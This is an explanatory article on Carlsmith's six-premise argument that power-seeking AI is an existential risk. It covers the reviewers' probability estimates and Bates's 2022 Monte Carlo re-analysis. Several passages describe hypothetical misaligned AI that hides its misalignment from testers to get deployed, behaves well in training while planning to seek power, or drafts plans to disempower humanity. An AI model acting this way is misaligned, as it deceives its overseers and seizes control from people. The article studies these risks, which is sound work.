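# Monte Carlo Re-analyses of Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument on Power-Seeking AI

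## The six premises and the probabilities of 2021

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that people build AI systems that permanently take control away from humanity. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In October 2022 a simulation that used other people's probabilities for the same six premises produced 1.6%, less than a sixth of Carlsmith's revised figure. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about AI, and some from the method used to combine many people's answers into one number, which researchers later debated a good deal.

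Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. His estimate covers only one route to such an event and excludes cases where people misuse AI against each other.

### APS systems

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, plan as agents and are strategically aware. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans as an agent if it makes and carries out plans, based on a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over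 people. Roughly, it could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but has no model of anything beyond the board, so it fails the last test. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance its own objectives. Carlsmith deliberately set the capability bar below "human-level AI", so the definition includes some systems that might pose little threat. The low bar raises the probability that APS systems arrive by 2070 and lowers the probability that any given one is dangerous.

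The argument includes the planning and awareness conditions because of instrumental convergence, the idea that power usually helps an agent reach its objectives, whatever they are. A capable planner that understands its situation therefore has some reason to acquire power. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

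### The chain

All six premises carry the same deadline, 2070, which Carlsmith picked because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims come true or fail. In plain words, with a short label for each:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: if so, there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: if all that holds, it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet look attractive enough to deploy.
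4. High-impact failures: if all that holds, some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (in 2021 dollars).
5. Disempowerment: if all that holds, the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. Catastrophe: if all that holds, this loss is an existential catastrophe.

The "if" clauses make every number after the first a conditional probability, the probability of a premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and, if it rains, a 40% chance that the organisers cancel a match. The chance of rain and a cancelled match is 50% × 40% = 20%. Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment is likewise conditional on misaligned AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone estimating it has to imagine that world, including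 what the damage would reveal about how hard the problem is. Carlsmith himself raised the worry that people do this badly, and that a chain of six steps may understate the risk as a result.

### Six numbers and the reasons for them

Carlsmith gave the timelines premise 65% and offered little argument for it. He relied on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra in which the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 was more than 65%. He also cited a 2017 expert survey in which the answers depended on the wording. The median expert gave a probability above 30% or above 50% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that labour would be fully automated by the same year. Carlsmith put little weight on those particular numbers. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, though anything under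 10% struck him as strangely confident.

Carlsmith assigned 80% to the incentives premise. Many tasks that people want done, such as running a company or designing an experiment, seem to require planning with a rich model of the world. Even for tasks that don't, the cheapest training methods might produce planners anyway. Carlsmith counts this as an incentive too, in the sense that if customers want tables and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants them to be flammable. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised, modular systems do the work without together forming an APS system.

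Carlsmith found the 40% for alignment difficulty the hardest estimate to think about, partly because the premise compares two difficulties. A system counts as "practically PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in unintended ways on any input it actually meets. It need not be safe in every conceivable situation, so developers can work on its objectives, limit its capabilities or control its circumstances. Carlsmith's March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, gives two reasons to expect trouble with objectives. The first is the use of proxies. Human approval is a decent stand-in for good behaviour until a much more capable system optimises hard for approval, at which point deceiving the approver may work better than pleasing them. The second, which he calls a problem with search, is that selecting for good performance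 on some criterion need not yield an agent that cares about the criterion. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans use condoms to prevent pregnancy.

However, Carlsmith noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress and that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The premise compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that are "attractive enough to deploy," which lowers its probability further, since tests would expose many misaligned systems before release. A system that hid its misalignment would have to care about being deployed, gain enough from deployment, and escape notice while people were looking for such behavior. He thought this possible, and predictable in some cases, but did not know how common to expect it to be. Companies might also knowingly deploy systems of doubtful alignment because the systems are profitable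 or because a competitor will deploy theirs.

Carlsmith gave high-impact failures a 65% probability. If the earlier premises hold, somebody is probably building systems that are tempting but unsafe to use, and he expected the least careful actors to go first and put pressure on the rest. He was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a comparison. The other 35% rests mainly on "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people in time, and on how badly companies and governments want to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The trillion-dollar threshold is lower than it may sound. Carlsmith equated it to about six Hurricane Katrinas and cited an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

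Carlsmith put the probability of disempowerment at only 40% because damage equal to six hurricanes is still far from the end of human control. People might bring the problem under control, especially if AI capabilities grow gradually. He still thought that a world that had reached this point would be in a bad position. The causes of the first failures would persist, and actors who spent extra on safety would be at a disadvantage against those who did not. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years after deployment and seek power only when their odds of success improved.

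Carlsmith gave 95% to the premise that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and admitted that he had not thought about it much. One objection is that very intelligent systems would converge on good values, so a future they controlled would be fine. Carlsmith doubts this, because a machine built to lose at chess would not start trying to win just because it became more intelligent. He allows that it might one day be good to share power with AI systems, but insists that humans should be the ones to choose this.

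The multiplication is then

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5.1%.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far | Chance that the chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

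The last two columns are calculated from Carlsmith's figures and show where his optimism comes from. The first three steps remove nearly 80% of the probability, before any deployed system has done serious harm. About two-fifths of that reduction is the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Assuming that they can be built by then, the same figures give an overall probability of 7.9%.

Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises, such as a laboratory building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive to do so. He called that adjustment unprincipled, and the headline estimate remained 5%.

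### Low settings, high settings and the revision of 2022

He did not regard the 5% as stable. Low-end estimates for the premises gave a product of about 1%, and high-end estimates gave about 40%. His own central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind that day. He published only these totals, not the low and high values for each premise, but assuming equal probabilities gives a rough idea of them. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, six at 61% to about 5%, and six at 86% to about 40%. Modest-looking shifts in each premise can therefore change the result by a factor of forty if they all go the same way.

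To check the framing, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises: 65% that APS systems become feasible, 35% that aligning them is much harder than building attractive misaligned ones, and 20% that the misaligned ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. Versions that add up the ways things go well gave about a 95% chance of safety. He thought the exercise was of some use but not much protection against bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

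In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen since April 2021 and was now more than 10%. He gave no new values for the premises, so readers cannot tell which beliefs had changed. With the other 2021 values unchanged, raising timelines to 100% gives 7.9%, and raising incentives to 100% as well gives 9.9%. Earlier or more certain arrival of APS systems therefore cannot explain the new estimate by itself, unless the extra point or two for scenarios outside the six premises made up the difference. Most likely he had also become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises. Doubling either alignment difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to 80% would be enough to bring the estimate above 10%.

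The 2021 values are therefore the only full set that Carlsmith attached to the report. They are the natural set to compare other people's answers with, although within about a year he had moved away from the overall probability they multiply to.

### Odds, averages and simulated draws

Carlsmith's six numbers are point estimates, or single values. The re-analyses replace them with distributions, which list the values a quantity might take and the weight on each. For example, if three equally trustworthy people put the chance of an event at 4%, 10% and 50%, their estimates form a distribution with one-third weight on each value.

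Reporting the three answers above as one number requires choosing a summary. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by the count, here 64% ÷ 3, or 21.3%. The median is the middle value when the answers are in order, here 10%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance, for example, has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. The three answers have odds of 1/24, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/216, and because there are three answers, the geometric mean is the cube root, 1/6. Dividing odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability, so 1/6 becomes 1/7, or 14.3%.

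So one small set of answers gives 10%, 14.3% or 21.3%. The three summaries also react differently when someone gives an extreme answer:

| Answers | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 10%, 50% | 10% | 14.3% | 21.3% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 10% | 2.2% | 20.0% |
| 4%, 10%, 99% | 10% | 43.5% | 37.7% |

The median does not depend on how extreme the outer answers are. The arithmetic mean changes little if one answer is 0.01% instead of 4%, since both are close to zero. The geometric mean of odds changes much more, because the odds at 0.01% are about four hundred times smaller than at 4%. A single answer of exactly 0% would make this mean zero.

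When each premise in a chain has its own distribution, the number of possible products grows quickly, and a Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to handle them. The computer draws a random value for each premise, multiplies the draws, records the product, and repeats this many thousands of times. In a toy argument with two premises, each is equally likely to deserve a probability of 10% or 90%. About a quarter of the runs draw two low values and give 1%, about half draw one of each and give 9%, and the last quarter draw two high values and give 81%. The arithmetic mean of the runs is 25%, the same as the product of the two averages, 50% × 50%. The median is 9%, and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5%.

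Carlsmith had tried something similar himself in 2021, with a rough model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for random sampling. He drew from low-to-high ranges for the different premises and found that the results spread somewhat less widely than his 1% to 40%. This is because independent draws are seldom all low or all high, and with six premises this happens far less often than with the toy argument's two. But he added that such sampling misses some correlations. A person who thinks alignment is hard may well also think that failures will be severe and correction slow, in which case low values do occur together, and so do high ones. If the two toy premises were always both low or both high, every run would give either 1% or 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%.

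## What the reviewers answered, 2021–2022

Carlsmith's own simulation used one person's ranges. The later re-analyses used other people's probabilities for the six premises, and the earliest of these probabilities came from reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked to read his draft.

Carlsmith released the draft in April 2021 with a forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The report was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but the views in it were his own. That December, he published ten reviews, his replies to some of them, and a spreadsheet of the reviewers' probabilities in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021). Four of the reviewers worked on AI safety or governance: Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known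 for its pessimism about AI. Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. Two reviewers stayed anonymous: a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

Carlsmith added a review by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023, bringing the total to twelve reviews. In October 2023 he added the answers of 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to publish it in the same format.

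### The question sheet

Every reviewer with answers in all six columns worked from the same premises, which Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* set out one at a time. For each part of the argument, the sheet had a short summary, a question about whether the reasoning was persuasive, and the premise with a request for a rough probability. Open Philanthropy warned reviewers that the claims were imprecise and that it wanted only a loose sense of their views, but it preferred even rough numbers to words like "plausible" or "significant risk".

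In a footnote, Open Philanthropy offered one way to define a reviewer's probability for a claim, by choosing between bets. If a reviewer would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on 1 than when a certain person becomes the next president, the reviewer thinks that person has less than a 10% chance. Changing the die until the reviewer no longer prefers either bet gives one number for each claim. Open Philanthropy did not ask reviewers how firmly they held their numbers, or for a range around them.

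Reviewers also knew Carlsmith's answers before they gave their own. His six probabilities were in the draft and appeared again near the end of the sheet, just before the question about the overall risk. Aschenbrenner adopted three of them in his completed sheet, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021): 80% for incentives, 40% for alignment difficulty and 65% for high-impact failures. Garfinkel, Tarsney and Wallace also gave exactly 80% for incentives, and Nanda and Lifland gave exactly 65% for timelines. These reviewers may have agreed with Carlsmith on reflection, or they may have started from his numbers and adjusted them too little.

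### The answers

The table lists the reviewers from lowest to highest overall estimate. A dash marks a missing answer. The "product" column is each reviewer's six answers multiplied together. The last column is the overall figure in the spreadsheet, which did not have to equal that product.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall |
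|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | >99% (unclear) | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | – | 2% |
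| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein (added 2023) | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland (added October 2022) | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
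| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | – | >77% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |

Seven of the twelve estimates were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it. The highest was more than three million times the lowest.

Soares has only one entry in the premise columns because he answered Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise version of the argument. The computer scientist skipped alignment difficulty and mostly gave bounds instead of exact numbers. According to a note in the spreadsheet, this reviewer may have misread the last premise and may have meant "above 0.99%" for timelines. Wallace gave no estimate for catastrophe.

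These gaps affect any resampling of the premise columns. Soares has to drop out unless the analyst makes up five answers for him, and Kokotajlo enters at 44% instead of the 65% he gave. The two most pessimistic reviewers therefore count for less than their overall answers would suggest. At the low end, the computer scientist also has to drop out, but Thorstad, whose estimate is far lower, stays in.

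### Which premises carry the disagreement

The six answers are multiplied together, so ratios between answers matter more than differences in percentage points. Raising one premise from 90% to 98% hardly changes the product, but lowering it from 40% to 0.1% divides the product by four hundred. The next table uses every answer that is a plain number, including Soares's for timelines and the computer scientist's for incentives.

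| Premise | Answers | Lowest | Median | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest | Same ratio without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 11 | 10% | 65% | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| Incentives | 11 | 20% | 80% | 90% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Alignment difficulty | 10 | 0.1% | 57.5% | 80% | 800 | 5.3 |
| High-impact failures | 10 | 10% | 64% | 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disempowerment | 10 | 0.5% | 57% | 95% | 190 | 4.8 |
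| Catastrophe | 9 | 50% | 90% | 98% | 2 | 2 |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have by far the largest ratios, mostly because of Thorstad's answers to these two premises. Together, they reduce the product by a factor of 200,000. With Carlsmith's 40% for both, Thorstad's overall estimate would be 0.7%. His objections in the spreadsheet include scepticism about permanent disempowerment and a wish for a more positive argument that capable agents tend to seek power. He continued to work on the second point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which argues that the leading mathematical results offered in support of that idea face five challenges.

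Excluding Thorstad's answers, the ratios are largest for timelines and high-impact failures. The ratio for high-impact failures depends on a single answer, the software engineer's 10%. The disagreement about timelines involves more reviewers, as three answered 30% or less and five answered 75% or more. Few reviewers disputed that there would be incentives to build APS systems, or that losing power to them would be a catastrophe.

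When a reviewer gave several low answers, the product of their six answers is very small. Two answers of 25% keep it at or below 6.25%, whatever the other four are. Thorstad gave four answers of 30% or less, Garfinkel gave three, Aschenbrenner, Wallace and the computer scientist gave two each, and the software engineer gave one. No other reviewer gave any. The four lowest overall estimates all came from the five reviewers who gave at least two such answers.

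The low answers are on different premises. Wallace doubts that APS systems will arrive by 2070, Garfinkel doubts most that aligning them will be as hard as Carlsmith argues, and the software engineer expects warning shots to prevent very costly failures. So the median answer on each premise looks fairly high. The medians in the table are close to Carlsmith's values, or well above them for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. They multiply to 9.8%, but the median of the twelve overall answers is only 2.75%.

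A reviewer with a low overall estimate can also be pessimistic about what happens if APS systems are built. Wallace's overall estimate is 2%, mainly because he gives only a 10% chance that APS systems will arrive by 2070. His next four answers multiply to about 17%, roughly twice the 7.9% that Carlsmith's figures give if APS systems do arrive by then. Aschenbrenner's overall estimate, by contrast, would be only 1.3% even with Carlsmith's timelines.

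### Reasons behind the numbers

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reached nearly the same low figure for different reasons.

Aschenbrenner accepted that aligned systems might be hard to build and that misaligned ones might do enormous damage, but he thought people would stop them. He argued that misaligned and powerful agents, such as China and Amazon, already exist and that rivals and institutions keep them in check. APS systems would likewise appear in a world full of other advanced AI, which people could use for defence. Governments could block chip shipments or bomb data centres, and he thought societies tend, if anything, to be too cautious with new technology. He concluded that a takeover would need either one system that improved itself extremely fast or many systems that deceived people for years without any of them exposing the others. He also halved the probability that a takeover would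 be a catastrophe. He thought people were most likely to tolerate a takeover by systems that were only slightly misaligned, such as an AI that pursued economic growth and neglected opera, and he suspected that an AI's values might turn out better than ours.

Carlsmith replied that his main worry did not require any single system to take over the world. Humans compete constantly and no individual has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future. Misaligned systems could also fail together without conspiring, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds them is building misaligned ones. He agreed that competition between AI systems could help, but only temporarily unless people also learned to build aligned systems that could keep up. The two men differ mostly over how long people could hold their own without such systems.

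Garfinkel, in his answers on the Open Philanthropy sheet, objected to an earlier premise, alignment difficulty, and gave it 15%. He did not see why a system with flawed objectives would usually seek power. Suppose that trainers punish an AI for anything close to violence and for using a door marked as a fire exit, but the training building has only one such door. In a new building, the AI might use other fire exits but still refuse to hurt anyone, so its objectives would be wrong in a harmless way. He also thought a good personal assistant was a long way from a system that conquers the world, since trainers would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour in between. He compared planes, which naturally fail by crashing, with trousers, which do not explode by accident, and regarded it as an open question which case a murderous AI resembles more.

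Carlsmith liked the comparison and conceded part of the point. Training systems to dislike bad forms of power-seeking, even if their other objectives were imperfect, was one of his own main sources of optimism. He feared that trainers would reward good behaviour that came from bad motives. A system that wanted power later might behave well during training because that served its plans, and training would then reinforce the planning along with the behaviour. He admitted that this was quite a specific story and that he would feel much better if he knew it never happened.

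Tarsney's 3.5% is close to Carlsmith's figure because their differences on individual premises largely cancel. Tarsney gave higher probabilities to alignment difficulty and disempowerment and lower ones to timelines, high-impact failures and catastrophe. He was somewhat more hopeful about avoiding high-impact failures. He also thought it plausible that in some of the worlds where AI systems seize power, humans should have given them power but refused, which makes the outcome less clearly a catastrophe. Nanda, at 9%, thought Carlsmith treated decisions to deploy AI too much as a rational weighing of pros and cons and said too little about people's biases.

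At the other extreme, Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three premises of the short version, where Carlsmith had 65%, 35% and 20%. He considered their product, 77%, a bit too low, partly because he believed that splitting an argument into steps biases the answer downward. Most of his remaining hope came from the chance that humanity has more time than he expected. He noted that fifteen years earlier people could name many things AI would have to do first, such as recognising images or playing Go well, and that machines had since done nearly all of them.

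Soares's argument required only that alignment be too hard to solve in the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He expected that period to be chaotic. For instance, developers might catch an AI drafting plans to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans stopped appearing, and carry on. He also thought that a system with deep enough scientific understanding could design something like self-replicating nanomachines and kill everyone at once, so there might be few smaller disasters to learn from.

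Carlsmith thought that laboratory heads who saw such plans would react much more strongly. He expected years of work on systems advanced enough to teach researchers about the real problem, and long delays before armies and companies handed important jobs to AI. Excessive caution might also help, as with nuclear power and cloning. He thought he differed from Soares because he gave more weight to the optimistic possibility on many separate questions, with the differences adding up. This fits their estimates, since his were lower than Soares's on all three premises, with the largest gap on the last.

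### Disagreement and uncertainty

The spreadsheet contains one number per person per premise. A re-analysis that fits a distribution to the numbers for one premise therefore measures the disagreement among about a dozen selected people, not how unsure each of them is.

The spread of the reviewers' answers can be very different from how unsure each reviewer is. If ten reviewers all answered 50% for timelines, the column would show no spread, even if each admitted that another week's thought might move their answer to 10% or 90%. If five answered 10% and five answered 90%, the column would show a large spread, even if every reviewer was sure of their number. Carlsmith is the only person in the spreadsheet with a published range. The question sheet gave his low-end estimate as about 0.1% and his high-end estimate as about 40%.

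Some researchers use the term meta-uncertainty for a distribution over what a probability estimate should be, and they often fit it to disagreement among experts. This makes sense for a reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right number and has no better guess of their own. The case for it is weaker here because Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers rather than drawing them at random from a larger group of experts, and because they had all read the same draft, which would tend to make their answers too similar.

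The answers also differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Soares used his own, broader idea of a dangerous system in place of Carlsmith's definition of APS systems. Garfinkel was unsure which outcomes count as permanent disempowerment, and he found the fourth and fifth premises hard to judge separately because a trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic. Aschenbrenner mostly counted only catastrophic takeovers for the disempowerment premise, and said he would have given a lower probability for catastrophe if he had counted milder ones. His 20% and 50% therefore depend on each other, and another reviewer's 50% for catastrophe might refer to a different set of outcomes. His review puts a question mark after both numbers, which the spreadsheet omits.

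## The October 2022 simulation that reported 1.6%

Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet covered about a dozen people it had picked. In October 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, put a version of Carlsmith's premises to 42 volunteers. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) drew thousands of random combinations from their answers. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%, while the geometric mean of odds across the random combinations corresponded to a risk of 1.6%.

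### The Future Fund's question

Bates wrote the essay for a competition that the Future Fund, a grant-maker in the FTX Foundation, opened in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, listed the beliefs behind its spending on AI and offered prizes to anyone who changed them. One belief was that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and therefore go extinct or have its future potential drastically reduced. Beckstead counted an AI as AGI if it transformed the world about as much as cheap systems that could do every human job would.

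An analysis that moved the fund's 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. Bates used 3% as his reference point throughout because the fund evidently regarded an estimate that low as a major change of view.

Beckstead described the 15% as fair betting odds, meaning he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against the proposition at those odds. Entrants were free to think about probability differently. Critics of the 1.6% figure later asked whether anyone should bet at those odds.

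Beckstead found Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable but thought the final estimate was perhaps somewhat low. He and Carlsmith were also estimating different things, because the fund assumed that AGI would arrive and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Without the timelines premise, Carlsmith's estimate is 7.9%, about half of the fund's figure, and the fund's lack of a deadline may explain part of the remaining gap.

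### The survey

Bates first searched the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where people often write about AI risk, for models that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each step a probability. He found Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, which all shared one structure. Well-known books and papers on the subject did not qualify because they contained no probabilities.

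Carlsmith and his reviewers had answered a different question from the fund's, so Bates wrote his own questionnaire. He recruited readers of the two forums and of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. He had meant to include the AI Alignment Forum, a more technical site, but misread his notes and left it out. Of the 42 people who replied, 14 described themselves as full or marginal experts.

The questionnaire still had six steps, but Bates dropped the timelines premise because the fund assumed the arrival of AGI. He added a step on whether people would refrain from deliberately giving AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. For each question, he took the geometric mean of the answers' odds and converted it back into a probability.

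| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | not a step | not a step |
| Incentives | 80% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| No deliberate misuse | not a step | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
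| Product | 5.1% (7.9% without timelines) | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 5% | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates's respondents were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on four of the five steps that both estimated. Some of the difference may come from the wording. Carlsmith's step on high-impact failures required misaligned systems to do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Bates asked whether AGI would meet "high-impact" inputs giving it the power to cause a lot of damage, and a respondent could agree without expecting any damage.

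The misuse question lowers the product of the average answers from 29.9% to 18.7%. Bates added it because he thought Carlsmith's chain did not separate an AI out of control from one that people misuse, but Carlsmith had already excluded misuse. The extra step probably also removes too much probability, because someone could misuse one AI system in the same world where a different system escapes control, and the product leaves out such worlds.

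Asked directly for the overall risk, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%, fairly close to the 18.7% implied by their answers on the separate premises. Bates took this as a sign of consistency. He thought the experts were more worried because people who find AI alarming are more likely to become experts on it. He attributed almost all of the gap between the groups to the disempowerment premise, where the experts gave 75.9% and the whole group 57.0%. But putting the experts' average for that premise into the whole group's calculation raises the product only from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half of the way to the experts' 29.6%.

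About a third of the respondents typed percentages in the wrong format, which Bates corrected using a check question at the end. One person gave a past year for the invention of AGI and explained that they thought it already existed. The only real change Bates made to the data was to replace answers of 100% with 99% and answers of 0% with 1%, because the geometric mean of odds doesn't work with 0% or 100%. He assumed that people who gave those answers meant "almost certain". He left other extreme answers alone, so someone who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%. He thought this was inelegant but harmless.

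Bates listed several faults in his survey. He had not told respondents to assume that no other disaster would strike first, and only some did. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways. Some held complicated views, such as expecting the probability to be either very high or very low, but could give only one number. Seven respondents expected AGI after 2070 and three expected it in 2070 exactly, although the fund's question assumed it would arrive by then. Bates found no significant difference between the earlier and later groups and kept everyone in.

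### A method from the Fermi paradox

Bates took his method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe Carlsmith uses. The paradox is that reasonable-looking estimates imply many civilisations in our galaxy, yet astronomers see no sign of any. The estimates usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of habitable planets around each star and the fraction on which life begins.

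According to Bates, earlier writers put one best guess into each factor and asked how many civilisations to expect, while Sandberg, Drexler and Ord asked how likely it was that there were none. Bates illustrated the difference with Scott Alexander's example, in which God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising, because it would only mean that the coin landed tails.

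To apply this idea, the three researchers collected published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation. They picked one estimate per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. Bates calls each result a synthetic point estimate because it may be a forecast that no single researcher has made. Together, the results approximate how uncertain the field is as a whole.

He expected the method to matter when the answer comes from multiplying conditional probabilities, people's estimates of them differ by factors of ten or more, and one possible outcome is enormously different from the rest. He thought AI risk met all three conditions, though he conceded that people probably disagree less about it than about some of the factors in the Drake equation. The Drake equation produces a number of civilisations, whereas Carlsmith's chain already produces a probability, and much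 of the later argument about averages starts from this difference.

With the survey answers in a spreadsheet, the procedure was simple:

1. Pick a respondent at random and take that person's answer on incentives.
2. Pick again at random for alignment difficulty, and again for each of the other four questions, so that one forecast may combine answers from six different people.
3. Multiply the six answers and record the product.
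4. Do this 5,000 times.

In an invented example, draws of 97%, 80%, 60%, 90%, 10% and 90% give a product of 3.8%. If the fifth draw were 57%, the survey's average for disempowerment, the product would be 21.5%. With 42 respondents and six questions, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations. The 5,000 runs are a small sample of these, but large enough to show the general shape of the distribution.

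Bates mostly explained why low draws matter so much. He compared the chain of six questions to a knockout tournament, in which even the best team goes out after one defeat. High and low answers don't cancel out when probabilities are multiplied. If a typical answer is 60%, the highest possible draw, 100%, raises the product by a factor of only 1.7, while a draw of 10% divides it by six and a draw of 1% divides it by sixty. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% bring the product down to 1.3%, and the last draw can't raise it.

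This can happen even if low answers are uncommon. By Bates's count, 19 of the roughly 250 answers in the survey were below 10%. If they were spread evenly over the questions, six draws would include at least one of them about 37% of the time.

### What the simulation gave

The essay contains three figures for the average risk, and they all come from the same answers:

| What Bates averaged | Type of average | Result |
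|---|---|---|
| Answers to each question, before multiplying them | Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% |
| The 5,000 products | Arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| The 5,000 products | Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The table suggests that the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Bates presented as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, also depends on the type of average used. When he multiplied the arithmetic means of the six questions without any simulation, he got 9.74%, almost the same as the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products. He attributed the small difference to missing answers. Random drawing therefore didn't shift the arithmetic mean, as expected when the draws are independent. The 18.7% is higher because the geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers very close to 100%, and the 1.6% is lower because the same average, applied to the products, gives extra weight to results very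 close to zero.

The 1.6% is an approximation. Computing the geometric mean of 5,000 values directly requires a 5,000th root, which Bates's computer failed to calculate, so he used a substitute he considered close enough. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would have given the exact figure.

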